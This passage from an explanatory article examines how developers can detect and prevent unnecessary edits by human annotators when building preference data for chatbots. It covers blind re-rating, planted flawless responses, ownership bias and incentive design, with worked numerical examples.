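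For edit pairs, a developer would look for features that edits consistently add or remove. The method might detect a preference for bullet points or a warmer tone, but it is less likely to detect corrected facts. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers that represent responses probably don't capture correctness. Changing one word may also change those numbers too little for the method to detect. The features it finds are correlations, so they don't show what caused people to choose a response.

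*Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a simpler tool that measures named traits, such as bold text, numbered lists and politeness. It would suit a developer who already suspects a particular habit.

### Comparing edits with stated reasons

Editors can also explain their changes. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had a Llama model compare each editor's summary of changes with the feedback on the original response. They removed any feedback that the summary didn't address, because the editor had probably ignored it and they didn't want to train a model to ignore feedback.

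This finds criticism without a matching change. To find unnecessary edits, a developer could instead look for changes without a matching criticism. In the bad edit of the destination wedding answer, this would pick out the word "complex" and the new material about paperwork.

A change without a matching criticism can still be necessary, since an editor may notice an error that everyone else missed, so such changes need review rather than automatic deletion. Editors' summaries of their changes can also mislead, since someone who has made a token edit can easily write "improved the wording". HelpSteer3 compared the feedback with these summaries, so its check could accept an editor's claim to have fixed something that was still wrong.

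There is some evidence that people's stated reasons for their choices reflect how the responses differed. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 annotators' explanations of their choices with the features that distinguished the two responses. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of these features, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted features that didn't apply to the pair. Many explanations are therefore vague enough to match a difference that isn't there.

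Software could suggest a reason for an edit and let the editor correct it, instead of asking for one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this approach in two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. After each choice, participants saw what a model inferred about their preferences and could correct it. In one version, they did this by choosing from categories that included "indifferent". The corrections helped the model predict people's other choices.

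An editing tool could likewise ask whether the annotator prefers "are sorry" to "apologise" or is indifferent. If the annotator honestly answered "indifferent", the developer would know not to count the pair as a win for either wording. But annotators who want to look diligent have a reason to avoid that answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the idea on edited text.

### Recording time and keystrokes

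Time records can show that an editor couldn't have done the job properly. Someone who returns a 700-word answer after 20 seconds has not read it. Keystroke records show what the final text doesn't, such as whether the editor swapped a word in the first sentence right away and then stopped, or tried several wordings before returning to the original.

Time and keystroke records are much less useful for edits that took a reasonable amount of time. An editor may read an answer carefully for five minutes, find nothing wrong and change a word just to show that they did some work. Their records could look the same as those of an editor who read just as carefully and corrected the one wrong word.

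A quick edit can still be a good one, because some errors are obvious. Timing editors might also lead to more unnecessary edits if those who know about it feel more pressure to look busy. Time records are therefore best used to choose which edits to inspect more closely.

### Blind re-rating

In blind re-rating, people who did not make the edit compare both versions without knowing which was edited. The developer should show the versions in random order and let raters say there is no difference. The comparison can reveal edits that made the text worse and habits that the editors share but readers don't value.

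Blind re-rating measures whether the edited version is better, not whether the edit was necessary. Readers may prefer "are sorry" even though the guidelines did not call for the change. The ratings can still help a developer learn what readers prefer, but they don't show whether editors follow instructions.

Raters also need the information the editor had. Without the delivery records, they can't tell whether "Tuesday" or "Thursday" is correct, and may choose at random. Highlighting the changed words would save them time, but it could suggest that something was wrong there.

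Detecting a small difference in quality takes many judgments. If two versions are equally good and three raters each choose at random, all three will choose the edited version one time in eight. A 3–0 result for a single pair is therefore weak evidence that the edit improved the text.

Combining judgments about the same kind of edit can help show whether readers prefer it. Suppose an editor replaced "apologise" with "are sorry" in 300 messages, and 300 raters each compare the original and edited versions of a different message. If raters have no preference, the edited version should win about half of the comparisons, and chance would rarely take the result outside 44% to 56%. A result of 70% would therefore be good evidence of a real preference. If the result were 51%, that would suggest that the developer should stop counting the change as an improvement.

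### Planting responses that need no edit

A developer can estimate how many edits are unnecessary by mixing flawless responses into the editors' ordinary work. Any change to a flawless response is unnecessary by definition, so the developer doesn't have to judge each change.

Suppose an editor changes 30% of the flawless responses and 70% of the ordinary ones. Some of the ordinary responses are faulty and others are fine. Let w be the share that are faulty, and assume that the editor changes all of those, as well as 30% of the fine ones:

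0.70 = w + 0.30 × (1 − w)

This gives w = 0.40/0.70, or about 57%. Out of 1,000 ordinary responses, 571 needed work and 429 did not. The editor changed all 571 faulty responses and 129 of the fine ones, so about 18% of the edited responses (129 of 700) had needed no edit.

The estimate falls if the editor misses some faulty responses. Suppose the editor changes only 90% of them. For the total to still be 700 edits, 667 responses must have been faulty, of which the editor changed 600. The other 100 edits, 14% of the total, were to fine responses. The developer can measure how many faulty responses the editor misses by also planting responses with known errors, as Sarti and colleagues did with the serious errors in their translations.

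Planting more flawless responses also makes the estimate more precise. If the 30% comes from only 50 flawless responses, the editor's true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 44%, and the 18% estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 33%. With 200 flawless responses, the range for the 18% estimate narrows to between 14% and 25%.

The method also assumes that editors treat the planted responses like other good ones. But a developer would probably choose unusually polished texts, whereas many acceptable responses are plain. If editors are more tempted to change the plain ones, the estimate will be too low. Editors who recognise the planted responses will also leave them alone more often.

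It can be hard to agree on which responses are flawless, so one option is to use those that several careful reviewers have independently judged to need no change. The responses that most HelpSteer3 annotators called perfectly helpful could have served this purpose, although a minority may have had good reasons to disagree.

The estimate counts responses that needed no edit. It doesn't count unnecessary changes to faulty responses, such as the new apology in the parcel message. To find those, a developer still has to examine the individual changes.

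### Measuring editors' bias toward their own work

Blind raters and editors may disagree about an edit because the editor is biased, or because they differ in training, strictness or knowledge of the task. To reduce these differences, a developer can have each edited text rated by its editor and by someone who edited a different text.

Suppose Ana and Ben each edit one response, and then both rate the original and edited versions of both responses from 1 to 10. The table shows invented ratings.

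| Text | Ana's ratings | Ben's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by Ana | 5 before, 8 after (+3) | 5 before, 6 after (+1) |
| Edited by Ben | 6 before, 7 after (+1) | 6 before, 8 after (+2) |

Ana and Ben rated their own edits as improving the text by 2.5 points on average, and each other's by 1 point. The 1.5-point difference estimates how much they favor their own edits. If Ana simply liked any change, she would also have rated Ben's edit as a large improvement, and the subtraction would remove that effect. A real study would need many editors and texts, and the developer would need to assign the texts to editors at random.

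Both people have to rate the original too, because working on a text may raise an editor's opinion of both versions.

Adjusting for each rater's general strictness would not remove an ownership effect. *ReasonEdit* (2026) converted annotators' scores for written critiques of edited images to percentiles, so that a 4 from a strict annotator counted for more than a 4 from a generous one. It also excluded one annotator with a severe bias. Under the same conversion, editors who overrate only their own texts would still place those texts near the top of their own range.

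Some of the 1.5 points may also come from differences in taste and knowledge, since Ana may have checked a fact that Ben didn't. The developer can even out their knowledge by giving both raters the same source material.

An experiment could separate ownership from taste by having some editors enter changes that another editor chose, while others only read the finished text. If those who entered the changes saw a larger improvement than the readers did, taste could not explain the difference, because neither group chose the wording. Randomly assigning small and large edits would also show whether changing three words is enough to produce a bias. No published study appears to have used this design on edited chatbot answers.

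### Making "no change needed" a good answer

The most direct way to prevent token edits is to let editors mark a response as needing no change and pay them the same for it. The guidelines should also say that leaving a good response alone counts as finished work, since editors may worry about looking lazy even if the pay is equal.

The Aya project's scoring rewarded unnecessary edits. Contributors earned one point for rating an example, another for editing the prompt and another for editing the answer, and their scores appeared on a public leaderboard. A contributor could therefore earn three points instead of one by making token edits to both parts of an example that needed no changes.

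About halfway through, the project introduced a new score meant to reward quality as well as quantity. It encouraged more edits, and one guideline was to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became noticeably longer afterward. The guidelines required many of these additions, and other contributors tended to rate longer examples more highly. Singh and colleagues had no comparison group, but the timing suggests that contributors responded to what the project rewarded.

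If editors earn the same fixed price per task whether or not they change the response, clicking "no change needed" could become the best-paid option for the time it takes. Planting errors in some responses would catch editors who click it without reading. An editor who approves everything would do perfectly on flawless responses but miss every planted error, so a developer needs to include both kinds of response.

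No published experiment seems to have tested whether an option like Beemo's "Already perfect" button, with equal pay, reduces unnecessary edits.

### Keeping good responses out of the editing queue

Developers can also avoid asking for edits to responses that don't need them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used feedback from a separate group to exclude the best responses from editing.

In the planted-response example, if such a filter removed 80% of the 429 fine responses and none of the 571 faulty ones, 86 fine responses would remain, and the editor would change 26 of them. The share of edited responses that had needed no edit would fall from 18% to about 4%.

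The real gain could be smaller. A filter will remove some faulty responses by mistake, and editors who know about the filter may be more likely to change the remaining good ones. Unnecessary changes to faulty responses would continue. Wang and colleagues did not compare their queue with an unfiltered one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Letting someone else judge the edit

If editors still make unnecessary changes, the developer can have someone else compare the two versions instead of automatically labeling the edited one as better. If that person prefers the original, the developer can label it as better. If neither is clearly better, the developer can leave the pair out of the preference data.

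Huang and Goyal got better results with judged labels, which supports this only indirectly, because a reward model made the judgments and the pairs did not come from human edits.

Judging every pair would add a lot to the cost of editing. A developer could start with a random sample from each editor, then check more work from editors whose versions reviewers often don't prefer to the originals. Editors should know that leaving a response unchanged won't count against them. Otherwise, the review could give them another reason to make a visible change.

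Most measures with direct experimental support repair data after people have produced it. For example, Jeong and colleagues reversed unsupported edits, and Movva and colleagues corrected harmful labels. Testing prevention would be fairly simple. A developer could give all editors the same mix of flawless and faulty responses, and randomly assign each editor either the usual instructions or a "no change needed" option that pays the same as an edit. The option would be worth keeping if editors who had it changed fewer flawless responses without missing more errors.
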